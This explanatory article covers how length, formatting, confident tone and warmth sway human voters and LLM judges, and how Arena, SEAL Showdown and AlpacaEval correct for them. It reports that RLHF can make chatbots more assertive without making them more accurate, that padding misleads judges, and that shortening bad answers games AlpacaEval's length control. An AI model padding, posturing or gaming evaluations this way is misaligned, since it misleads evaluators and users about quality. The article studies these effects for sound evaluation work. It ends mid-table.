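# Style controls, calibration penalties and claim-level fact checks as remedies for cheap persuasive cues

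## What are cheap persuasive cues, and what does it mean to control for them?

People who compare chatbot answers respond to presentation as well as content. A cheap persuasive cue is a feature of a text that raises approval or belief and takes little effort to add, whether or not the content is right. The usual examples are length, headings, bold type, a warm manner, a string of references and a confident tone.

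A persuasive cue is cheap if a wrong answer can carry it as easily as a right one. A computer program that passes a thorough set of tests has to be more or less correct, but anyone can put a wrong answer in bold by typing four asterisks. *VoirDire* (2026), a paper on language models that grade answers, reprints an example from an earlier benchmark in which the original answer explains night and day by the Earth's rotation, in plain sentences. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, then added a heading, sun emojis, and bold on the words "Earth's rotation" and "daylight", without changing the explanation. In another set of rewrites, GPT-4 added references instead. Either change takes one request to a language model, which would do the same for a false explanation.

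In an invented example, a chatbot gives two answers to a user who asks why the leaves of her lemon tree are turning yellow. Answer A is plain, has 300 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word), and makes four factual claims, all true. Answer B has 900 tokens, uses headings and bold, and sounds certain throughout. It makes ten factual claims about lemon trees, seven of them true. Its main point is a diagnosis, given with 95% confidence, that has a 60% chance of being right. The diagnosis is not counted among the ten claims, which anyone could look up, because it concerns this one tree. Someone in a hurry may well prefer B.

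### How a liking for cues reaches the models

One reader's preference for B would matter little if developers did not measure and train chatbots by such preferences.

Public comparison sites, or arenas, collect them as votes. In each comparison, called a battle, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models side by side, and picks one or declares a tie. The operators turn many thousands of battles into a ranking, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, a regression that gives every chatbot one strength score. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied the French government's arena, Compar:IA, in *What Wins a Vote?* They stress that such rankings measure preference and do not directly measure factual accuracy. If voters lean towards answers like B, models that write like B rank higher, and developers who want a high rank have a reason to build more such models. *compar:IA*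 (2026), a paper that describes the site's data, acknowledges that some users may not read both answers carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting.

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often use an LLM judge instead, a language model that receives the prompt and both answers and returns a verdict. Developers use these verdicts to rank models and to select answers for training. LLM judges have their own biases, and *OffsetBias* (2024) names a preference for longer answers, regardless of quality, as one of the most prominent.

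Persuasive cues enter a chatbot's answers most directly through training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect human choices between pairs of answers and fit a second model to predict them. That model assigns each new answer a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the chatbot to maximize it. The procedure doesn't record why people chose as they did. If they chose the more assertive answer more often, the reward rises with assertiveness, and the chatbot becomes more assertive whether or not its answers become more accurate.

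### Experiments on presentation

Researchers cannot tell from votes alone whether a cue persuaded voters, since good answers may also be long and tidy. They have to change the presentation while keeping the content the same, or record errors separately from approval.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied the tone of a model's answers. Before some prompts, they placed a hidden instruction telling the model to answer either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and with uncertainty. Crowdworkers, told to use Wikipedia or Google, marked factual errors in the answers. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 answers more carefully to estimate the true error rate.

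Crowdworkers reported factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary answers, and the researchers in 20.3%. The figures were 7.1% and 12.5% for cautious answers, and 2.2% and 24.6% for assertive ones. The researchers therefore found the most errors in the assertive answers, where the crowdworkers reported the fewest. Content was not quite fixed, because cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer statements that could be wrong. But both sets of readers judged the same kind of answer within each group, and the gap between them grew from about 5 points for cautious answers to about 22 for assertive ones. A greater weakness is that the "experts" were the researchers themselves, who had a hypothesis to test. A more recent experiment, *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), points the same way, at least for labels. A high-confidence label raised perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77, about as much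 as being correct did.

Hosking and colleagues also looked for the cue in trained models. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality were closely correlated (0.68). At a given level of rated quality, Meta's Llama 2 13B sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B. Meta had used reinforcement learning from human feedback, while Cohere had fine-tuned on preference scores without it. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and it is hardly more than that, because the two companies' training also differed in other ways.

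Length was the main cue in an experiment by Wu and Aji (2023), reported in *Style Over Substance*. GPT-4 wrote twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. Some were correct, some had factual errors of varying severity, and some had spelling or grammar mistakes. Each kind was written at about 100 words and again at about 50. Wu and Aji reviewed the answers by hand and revised those that did not follow the instructions. This gave 5,280 comparisons. The judges were 377 crowdworkers, 20 experts (who saw a sample of 200), GPT-4, and Anthropic's Claude-1. The results are reported as Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Every version starts at 1000 and gains points by winning comparisons.

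| Version of the answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |

Crowd raters scored long answers with several major errors 55 Elo points above short correct ones, which corresponds to an expected score of about 58% in direct comparisons. The major errors were obvious, such as a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee a day in an answer on coping with stress. Experts ranked the answers with major errors far down, but rated answers with several minor errors level with the short correct ones. GPT-4 rated the answers with several minor errors 110 points above the short correct ones.

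Some of this may be reasonable, because the judges were told to consider "level of detail" among other things, and a 50-word answer has less of it. Wu and Aji therefore repeated the test with separate questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language. When asked about accuracy alone, GPT-4 reversed its preference and rated the short correct answer well above the long one with several minor errors, 1158 to 993. The crowd still favoured the long one, 1036 to 963.

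Those models are long out of date. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven later judges, though none is among the newest now. Each item pairs a correct answer with one that contains a planted error. In one variant, a model rewrote both answers in a polished style. In another, it padded the flawed answer to about twice its length. A judge gets credit only if it picks the correct answer in both the plain and the altered version.

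On the full set, most judges scored above 90% on most of the conditions tested, much better than the older results would suggest. The researchers then selected 245 hard items that at least one judge had got wrong. With padding, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still scored 84.7% on these, while GPT-4o scored 20.4% and GPT-4o-mini 10.6%. A judge could lose an item because padding misled it or because it had missed the planted error even in the plain version. The effect of padding is clearer for Llama-3.3-70B, which scored 73.9% with polish and 32.2% with padding. If both figures cover the same items, padding alone turned a right verdict into a wrong one on at least four in ten of them. Because these are hard cases, that figure is a poor guide to how often padding changes a verdict in ordinary use.

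Expertise only partly protects human voters from persuasive cues. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, collected 26,804 votes on medical answers from more than 736 clinicians, who also scored the answers for accuracy and harmlessness. In the 5,168 comparisons with complete ratings of both answers, clinicians chose the answer they had scored lower on accuracy only 2.1% of the time, and the one they had scored lower on harmlessness only 4.0% of the time. But the chosen answer scored no higher on accuracy in 39.0% of cases and no higher on harmlessness in 46.0%, so something else must have settled many of those votes. Winning answers were longer on average.

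When the researchers then tried to predict the votes, length, clarity and completeness together did slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness (0.588 against 0.551 on a measure of fit where 0 means no help at all). This does not show that style beats safety. The paper classes all three features as "surface", but the clinicians themselves had rated clarity and completeness, and most doctors would count a missing step in a treatment plan as a fault of substance. The 2.1% and 4.0% may also be too low, because the same person gave both the vote and the ratings, and such judgements influence each other. Hosking and colleagues saw this when they showed crowdworkers answers to a different question. The workers marked these answers down for factual errors too, although being off topic does not make a statement false.

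### Precise numbers, references and the sheer count of claims

A figure such as "37.4%" looks like a measurement, but a language model can write one without measuring anything. Such figures could plausibly be a cheap cue, though the evidence is thin.

The closest finding is about LLM judges. *OffsetBias* describes a "concreteness bias", in which judges give more credit to answers with specific details, such as citations of authorities, numerical values and technical terms. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) adds that this bias is harmful because judges neglect whether the details are correct, which rewards a model for inventing them. Both papers group numbers with other kinds of detail.

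In the best experiment on human readers, *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people marked on a slider how far they believed a statement, saw an AI response, and then marked their belief again. The responses had little or much detail, and low, medium or high confidence. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone were associated with the largest changes of belief. Very confident responses also shifted beliefs but made fewer people change sides. However, the detailed responses added statistics, citations and other facts all at once. None of these three works varies a number while keeping the rest of the text the same, so it is only a plausible guess that precision persuades on its own.

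Some evidence suggests that references act as a persuasive cue. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of chatbot answers seemed to take many citations as a sign of credibility, and none of them mentioned that 48 sources were missing from one answer they had rated highly. The number of claims may work in a similar way. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the total number of claims predicted the effect on listeners better than the number of accurate claims. If that pattern holds, B would gain persuasiveness from all ten of its claims, including the three false ones.

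### Controlling for a cue

In statistics, controlling for a variable means comparing cases as if they had the same value of that variable. In the lemon tree example, this means asking which answer voters would have chosen if A and B had the same length and formatting. Of the three remedies, only style controls do this; calibration penalties and claim-level fact checks remove the cues' advantage in other ways.

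Arenas apply style control to their rankings. It uses the votes to estimate how strongly length and formatting correlate with winning, then scores the models with those differences held equal. A calibration penalty applies to stated confidence, and penalizes B for claiming 95% when 60% was warranted. Claim-level fact checking splits the text into individual claims and compares each one with evidence. All four of A's claims are supported, and seven of B's ten.

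The three remedies can score the same answer differently. Under style control, B's three false claims affect its score only to the extent that voters noticed them. Fact checking doesn't take the headings into account, and a calibration penalty for B's 95% confidence would be just as large if B had no bold type.

Style control also requires deciding what counts as style, which people dispute. Suppose B has the heading "Check the drainage first". The heading may make the answer more useful by helping the owner of the tree find the step she needs. If the instruction under it is wrong, the same heading makes a mistake look well organized. A program that counts headings records one heading in both cases. Zilinskas and colleagues meet this problem in the French votes, where answers with more bold type tend to win. Their data fit two explanations. Formatting may sway people independently of content,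 in which case an adjustment removes a bias, or better models may also structure their answers better, in which case it removes part of their merit.

Length is harder still. B gives its reader seven true statements and A only four, so the extra 600 tokens are not all padding, even though they come with three false statements. Readers also differ in how much detail they want. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, contrast a software developer who wants short, precise replies with a creative writer who values elaborate ones. They computed separate rankings for 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a large public platform. On average, these rankings had almost no correlation with the overall one under the Bradley-Terry model (0.04) and a moderate correlation under Elo (0.43). Some of those users had cast only 25 votes, so chance must account for part of the variation. Still,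 a single correction for length ignores the difference between what the developer and the writer want.

A confident tone raises the same difficulty. It is useful information when it comes from a careful adviser, who sounds sure only with good reason. It becomes a cheap cue when the speaker can sound sure without effort or penalty.

Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that only an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed could tell the two explanations apart. This is difficult to do cleanly because a model that adds formatting or references may also rephrase or expand the answer, as *VoirDire* notes about GPT-4's rewrites.

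## How does a leaderboard subtract length and formatting from votes?

Style control adds measured style differences to the regression that ranks the models. The best-known version comes from Chatbot Arena, a site described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). The site began as a research project of LMSYS, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became a company called LMArena, since renamed Arena.

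### From votes to scores

In the Bradley-Terry model, each chatbot's strength is a positive number, and the chance that one chatbot beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. With strengths of 3 and 2, the stronger one wins 60% of battles, which is the same as odds of 3 to 2. Logarithms turn this ratio into a subtraction. If β stands for the logarithm of a model's strength, then

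log-odds that the left answer wins = β(left) − β(right)

and the probability of a win is 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds)).

LMSYS's August 2024 post *Does style matter?*, which introduced style control, sets this up as a logistic regression. Each battle is a row of data with one column per model. The left-hand model's column holds 1, the right-hand model's column holds −1, and all others hold 0. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won and 0 otherwise.

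A program then fits β to the recorded votes by adjusting all the scores together to minimize the average loss over all battles. The loss for each battle is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the current scores assign to the actual result. If the scores give a model a 60% chance of winning, the loss is 0.51 when it wins and 0.92 when it loses.

Odds multiply along a chain of opponents. If one model beats a second at 3 to 2, and the second beats a third at 3 to 2, the first should beat the third at 9 to 4, or 69% of the time, even if no voter has compared those two. This lets the site rank hundreds of models without collecting votes on every pair.

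Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction. Operators therefore fix one model's score and measure the others relative to it. LMArena fixed an old Mixtral model at 1114 for the graphs in *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025. Published ratings also use the chess scale, on which a 400-point difference means tenfold odds, so one unit of β is 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points.

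The regression also gives more weight to less common kinds of battles, so that new models with few votes are fairly represented. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company improved this weighting in July 2025, which widened confidence intervals and produced more ties.

### Adding style to the regression

LMSYS added four measurements: the number of tokens in each answer, and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The last three come from Markdown, the simple markup in which chatbots format their text. For each measurement, the regression uses a relative difference:

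(left − right) / (left + right)

The result depends only on the ratio of the two answers' lengths and always lies between −1 and 1. LMSYS chose this formula because a 20-token gap hardly matters between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, where the result is 0.02, but is large between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, where it is 0.33. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark that also controls for length, uses a different formula.

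In the lemon tree example, suppose B appears on the left. The relative length difference is (900 − 300) / (900 + 300), or 0.5. For headers the fraction is 1, because A has none. The formula is crude here, since the fraction would be 1 whether B had one header or twelve.

LMSYS then normalizes each fraction but doesn't explain how in the post. The usual way is to divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread across all battles. Each coefficient then gives the effect of a typical-sized difference, so the effects of length and bold type can be compared.

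The extended regression is

log-odds that the left answer wins = β(left) − β(right) + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × headers + γ₃ × bold + γ₄ × lists

where length, headers, bold and lists stand for the normalized differences. Each γ is a single number for all models. The program fits β and γ together with the same loss as before, and the style-controlled ranking uses only β. In effect, it ranks the models as they would do in battles where every style difference was zero.

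In an invented example, models L and S meet in 1,000 battles. In 500 of them, their answers are equally long and each model wins half. In the other 500, L's answer is longer by one standard deviation, and L wins 60%. L therefore wins 55% overall, and the ordinary regression puts it about 35 points ahead. With a length term, the regression can fit both halves of the data exactly by giving the models equal scores and setting the length coefficient at 0.405, the natural logarithm of L's 3-to-2 odds of winning when its answer is longer.

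This works because L and S sometimes wrote answers of equal length. If L's answers had always been longer by the same proportion, the battles between L and S alone could not have separated L's ability from its length, and the estimate would have required battles with other models.

The same numbers could also arise if L wrote longer answers only where the question needed them and won those battles for that reason. The regression would still subtract L's whole lead.

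### What the correction changed in August 2024

LMSYS fitted the regression three ways, with these coefficients:

| Style terms included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

These values come from votes on models that have long since been replaced. Length had the dominant effect, and LMSYS called the formatting effects "second order". Without a length term, the coefficient for lists more than triples, presumably because answers with lists tend to be long and the coefficient then also reflects length. The length coefficient can likewise include the effects of anything unmeasured that correlates with length, including quality.

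In the lemon tree example, if B's relative length difference of 0.5 is one standard deviation, its odds of winning rise by a factor of exp(0.249), or about 1.28. This adds about 43 rating points, giving B a 56% chance of beating an otherwise equal model. If the standard deviation were only 0.25, B would be two standard deviations longer than A, and the advantage would double to about 87 points, or a 62% chance. Headers and bold type, at one standard deviation each, would add only about 7 points.

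With a length term in the regression, a vote for the longer answer, B, raises its model's score by less than it otherwise would. Each battle's effect on the scores is proportional to the gap between the result and the prediction. For two equally strong models, the ordinary regression predicts a 50% chance that B wins, so the gap is 0.50 if it does. The length term raises that prediction to 56%, which makes the gap 0.44 if B wins and 0.56 if A wins. These figures are the same whether the statements in B's extra 600 tokens are true or false.

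The rankings moved a good deal. LMSYS reported these overall ranks, among others:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

The two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, had shared sixth place with much larger ones, which puzzled users. Their fall is consistent with the suspicion that presentation had raised their rank, but does not prove it. On difficult prompts, which LMSYS ranked separately, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14 to 7 and Grok-2-mini fell from 5 to 13. LMSYS also wrote that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, rose substantially, but in LMSYS's own tables the model stayed at 6 overall and rose only from 4 to 3 on difficult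 prompts.

Some of these changes in rank look larger than the underlying changes in score. Five of the listed models tied for sixth place before the correction, and when scores are this close, a few points can move a model several places. These ranks are also not directly comparable with current ones, because Arena now gives each model its own rank and separately reports how far that rank might vary.

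### Emojis and tone

In April 2025 the same site tested whether warmth had a similar effect. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added each answer's emoji count and tone to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, sorted the answers into five classes of tone, from very negative to very positive. It was instructed to ignore the user's messages and judge only how the chatbot expressed itself. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or cheerful, and "neutral" meant calm and factual.

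The length coefficient came out at 0.238, close to the 0.249 of the previous August. Headers had 0.029, lists 0.020 and bold 0.014. Emojis had −0.004, so there is no sign that they helped once the other features were in the regression, although Chen and colleagues had suspected that they would. The tone coefficients were small but mostly in the expected order:

| Tone | With length and formatting terms | Without them |
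|---|---|---|
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 |

The coefficients for warm answers are larger without the other style terms, which suggests that warm answers also tended to be longer or more heavily formatted. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick were among the models that fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which has a more subdued style, rose.

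Chen and colleagues also counted how often an answer in one tone beat an answer in another. Each row below gives the percentage of wins for the tone at its left:

| | against very negative | against negative | against neutral | against positive | against very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | – | 65 | 54 | 40 | 43 |
| Negative | 35 | – | 36 | 29 | 22 |
| Neutral | 46 | 64 | – | 41 | 36 |
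| Positive | 60 | 71 | 59 | – | 45 |
| Very positive | 57 | 78 | 64 | 55 | – |

Answers with a calm, factual tone lost to answers with every other tone except the mildly negative one. Very negative answers did surprisingly well, which Chen and colleagues attribute to users who ask chatbots to insult them for fun and vote for the one that does.

Tone appears to have a much larger effect in the win rates than in the regression. A 64% win rate for very positive over neutral corresponds to about 98 rating points, while the tone coefficients are a few points each. This comparison is rough because the post does not explain how the tone classes enter the regression. The table separates battles only by tone, so its win rates also include the effects of length and of the models themselves. If the newest models were both better and more cheerful, cheerful answers would win more often even if voters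 did not care about cheerfulness.

Dismissive answers raise a similar problem, because a chatbot that refuses a request may well sound negative, and the user may be voting against the refusal rather than the tone.

None of the added terms measures how certain an answer sounds. The leaderboard therefore corrects for B's confident manner in the lemon tree example only where it coincides with length, formatting or warmth.

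### How Arena uses style control now

Style control started as an alternative view of the ranking and later became the default, but the exact date is hard to confirm. When LMArena announced its relaunch in May 2025, it mentioned style control as a feature without calling it the default. On 26 August 2025 the company wrote that it would be "defaulting" its search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which makes sense only if style control was already the default. According to its policy page, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the company has logged every method change since July 2025. The log has no entry for this switch, so it probably happened before then.

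LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page on a third-party benchmark tracker, labels the style-controlled text ranking of 28 October 2026 the default view. This is weak evidence, but it agrees with the rest of the evidence. LMArena has also released Arena-Rank, the package that computes its rankings. There it describes style control as an extension of the Bradley-Terry model for "contextual features", a general term for any added measurement of a battle.

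Chen and colleagues had announced that sentiment control would soon extend to every category of the leaderboard, but tone probably never became part of the default correction. When LMArena released 140,000 conversations from the spring and summer of 2025, it described the data supplied for style control as counts of tokens and Markdown elements and did not mention tone. It also found the style coefficients "fairly stable" over time.

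The search leaderboard ranks chatbots that look things up on the web. It opened on 6 August 2025, and less than three weeks later the company removed style control from the default view. The company said that style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat, and that it wanted to study them first. It published no coefficients with this decision, and the changelog, which runs to late October 2026, has no later entry on the outcome. Because γ is an average over one site's users and tasks, a correction estimated from casual chat may be wrong for a question that calls for sources.

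On 12 May 2026 Arena added two terms that concern the circumstances of a battle rather than the writing. Since March, it had turned 10% of one-to-one chats into battles partway through by bringing in two randomly chosen models. Arena found that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organisation as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation. The new terms, one for each bias, adjust for these advantages in the rankings for text, images, search and documents.

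LMArena had seen an earlier sign of the second bias in the 2025 data. Google's Gemini models did worse in later rounds of a conversation, but the drop was smaller when the preceding answer also came from a Gemini model.

These terms are easier to defend than a length term. Appearing on the left doesn't make an answer better, so whatever the position term removes is bias. A length term can also remove credit for real quality, because extra length can improve an answer.

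### SEAL Showdown and loading time

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, applies a similar correction to its leaderboard, as it describes in *SEAL Showdown* (2025). Users chat with a model of their choice, and the interface occasionally offers them a comparison between an answer from that model and one from a challenger, without naming either. Users can prefer either answer, or call both good or both bad. Scale AI counts a tie as half a win.

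Scale AI's regression starts with a constant, which accounts for a general leaning towards one side, and a term for the model already in use. It then adds style terms for the differences between the answers in tokens, Markdown elements and loading time. Scale AI describes the length term as the plain difference in tokens, whereas Arena uses a proportion. The plain difference is 600 tokens for A and B, and it is also 600 for answers of 4,300 and 4,900 tokens, although hardly anyone would notice the second gap.

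In the raw votes, length was strongly associated with winning. The left answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the right one and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Users also preferred answers with more formatting and, less predictably, answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a delay as a sign that the model is thinking harder, but that something unmeasured could explain the pattern instead.

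Each control moved different models:

| Model | No control | Loading time only | Length only | Markdown only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most from the length control. OpenAI's o3 gained four places from the Markdown control alone. The version of o3 that Scale AI used formatted its answers inconsistently, and the company showed them unchanged. The Markdown control therefore offsets what may be a fault in the connection between o3 and Scale AI's system. That is a good use for it, though Scale AI lists the missing formatting as a possible confounder that it still has to study.

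The loading-time control is harder to justify. "Thinking" versions of a model are slow because they do more computing before they answer. In Scale AI's own data, thinking versions of Claude beat the ordinary ones on difficult prompts, though such prompts were too rare to change the overall result much. If the extra computing both delays an answer and improves it, controlling for the delay also removes some of the improvement from the score. Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) fell from second to seventh under this control alone, and the ranks don't show how much of that fall came from removing real improvement.

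### The missing randomised trials

LMSYS acknowledged this weakness from the start, calling its analysis "still observational", meaning that nobody had assigned the lengths and formats at random. Without random assignment, a regression can remove the effect of a confounder (something that influences both style and votes) only if someone has measured it. LMSYS gives the example of a chatbot that reasons step by step before answering a difficult question, which makes its answer both longer and more likely to be right. Voters may reward the correct answer, while the regression attributes their votes to length. Chen and colleagues repeat the caveat for tone, since cheerful answers may also be better. Zilinskas and colleagues faced the same problem with formatting in the French votes.

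LMSYS said it looked forward to running randomised trials on length, Markdown and other features to settle the matter. Arena has apparently not published any. Its copy of the post, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang's *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, still described the trials as future work in October 2026, and the changelog lists none. The company may have run some without announcing them there.

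The site could easily run a trial of formatting by showing a random half of its voters an answer with its Markdown and the other half the same words as plain text. No model would have to rewrite anything. The difference in win rates would be the effect of formatting, including any real help the headings gave the reader. Length is harder to test this way because nobody can cut B from 900 tokens to 300 without deciding which of its claims to leave out.

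## How is length removed when the judge is a language model?

AlpacaEval uses an LLM judge instead of human voters. Researchers at Stanford University built it to test chatbots during development. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure and adds a correction for length.

The benchmark has a fixed list of 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each one. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, reads the two answers in random order and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities, as a percentage, is the win rate. A model compared with itself gets 50%.

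The first version did not correct for length because its developers had found similar biases in human judges. After the benchmark became a public leaderboard, it turned out that models could gain a lot from the judge's bias toward long answers, probably more than they could have gained from human readers.

### The three terms of the regression

Length control fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

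log-odds that the tested model wins = (θ(model) − θ(baseline)) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψ(model) − ψ(baseline)) × γ(instruction)

The first term is the difference in general strength, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

The second term accounts for length. In it, d is the length of the tested model's answer minus that of the baseline's answer, and s is the standard deviation of such differences. The function tanh flattens out towards 1 and −1. A difference of one standard deviation gives 0.76, two give 0.96 and three give 0.995, so extra length beyond about two standard deviations hardly changes the prediction. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdicts on this model depend on length. Each model has its own φ, whereas Arena fits one length coefficient for all models.

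The third term accounts for how hard each instruction is for the baseline, which may be better at programming than at poetry, for example. The parameter γ measures this difficulty, and the ψ values set how much it affects the comparison. The term is meant to make the other estimates more precise, and it stays in the final score.

Dubois and colleagues first estimate γ for all 805 instructions from the whole leaderboard. They then hold those values fixed and fit the remaining coefficients for each model separately, so adding a model doesn't change the scores of older ones.

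The adjusted win rate estimates what the judge would have decided if both answers had been equally long. In that case, d and tanh(d) are both zero, so the length term disappears. The other two terms give a probability for each of the 805 instructions, and the adjusted win rate is the average of those probabilities.

In the lemon tree example, suppose the baseline wrote A, the tested model wrote B, and B's extra 600 tokens equal one standard deviation. If φ is 1 and the other two terms add up to −0.2 (both values are invented), the length term is 0.76, the log-odds are −0.2 + 0.76 = 0.56, and B has a 64% chance of winning. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.2 and B's chance is 45%. Removing the term turns a preference for B into a slight preference for A, although nobody has shortened B or checked its claims. The 45% is a prediction based on how the verdicts varied with length across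 the other instructions.

Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, a step through which a cause produces its effect. The choice of model affects the length of the answer, which in turn affects the judge. Removing that step leaves the model's direct effect, which is the right quantity only if the extra length had no value in itself. They list as a limitation that the method assumes one wants to compare the answers as if they had the same length.

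### The tests of 2024

To see how easily a model could raise its score by writing more, Dubois and colleagues gave several models one of two additional prompts. One asked for as much detail as possible, the other for the shortest answer that still contained everything necessary. These were the win rates, in percent:

| Model | Win rate | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
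| GPT-4 Turbo | length-controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | raw | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | length-controlled | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | length-controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | raw | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | length-controlled | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | raw | 7.4 | 9.2 | 12.8 |
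| GPT-3.5 Turbo | length-controlled | 15.8 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the gap between the concise and detailed versions shrank from 41 points to 10, and for Mixtral it nearly vanished. The correction helped less with the other models. Claude 2.1 could still gain 12 points by switching from concise to detailed answers, down from 15, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo the gap grew slightly, from 5.4 points to 6.2. Dubois and colleagues report that the spread fell from 25% to 10%, but they measure it relative to each model's score. The correction raised the scores of these weaker models, so a similar gap in points became a smaller percentage of the score. Some of the remaining gap may also be deserved, since a detailed answer can be better than a terse one.

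Models with short answers rose on the March 2024 leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 climbed 20 places, while several preference-tuned open models fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with the suspicion that open models had exploited the judge's bias toward long answers.

The correction also created a new way to cheat. Someone could cut a model's bad answers to a few characters and leave the good ones at full length. The regression would then attribute the losses to the short length and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the controlled one was 25.9%. They added a small penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results first to the model's weakness. This lowered the controlled win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

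The best-known result is that length control raised the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Agreement with Arena is also a weak test of whether the correction isolates quality, because Arena's voters favour length too. The higher correlation suggests that the GPT-4 judge had favoured length more than the voters did, but it does not measure the preference for length that they share.

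Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, using a later Arena ranking, from August 2024, that covered more models. Length control raised the correlation with the ordinary ranking only from 0.944 to 0.953, but it raised the correlation with a length-adjusted version from 0.917 to 0.969. Length control therefore seems to bring the judge closer to what voters prefer apart from length, though two rankings both adjusted for length could be expected to agree better anyway.

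### Length as information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that the judge responds to length mainly because longer answers contain more information. They divide the quality a judge sees in an answer into two parts. "Desirability" covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and by definition doesn't depend on length. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer, which generally grows with length. They measure it as conditional entropy (roughly, how varied and unpredictable the text is, given the instruction).

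They tested the two parts separately on GPT-4 Turbo, which served as both baseline and judge. An answer pasted three times in a row lost to the original more often than it won, and so did answers filled with broad, unrelated details. The judge evidently did not favor answers for length alone. However, repetition is crude padding that any judge should detect, and the more careful padding in the experiment by Li, Liu and colleagues misled several judges on hard items.

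Hu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 Turbo for answers within set ranges of words and compared them with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words:

| Words requested | Average words written | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7 | 43.8 |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6 | 51.0 |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2 | 54.3 |
| 800–1000 | 913 | 67.0 | 36.2 |

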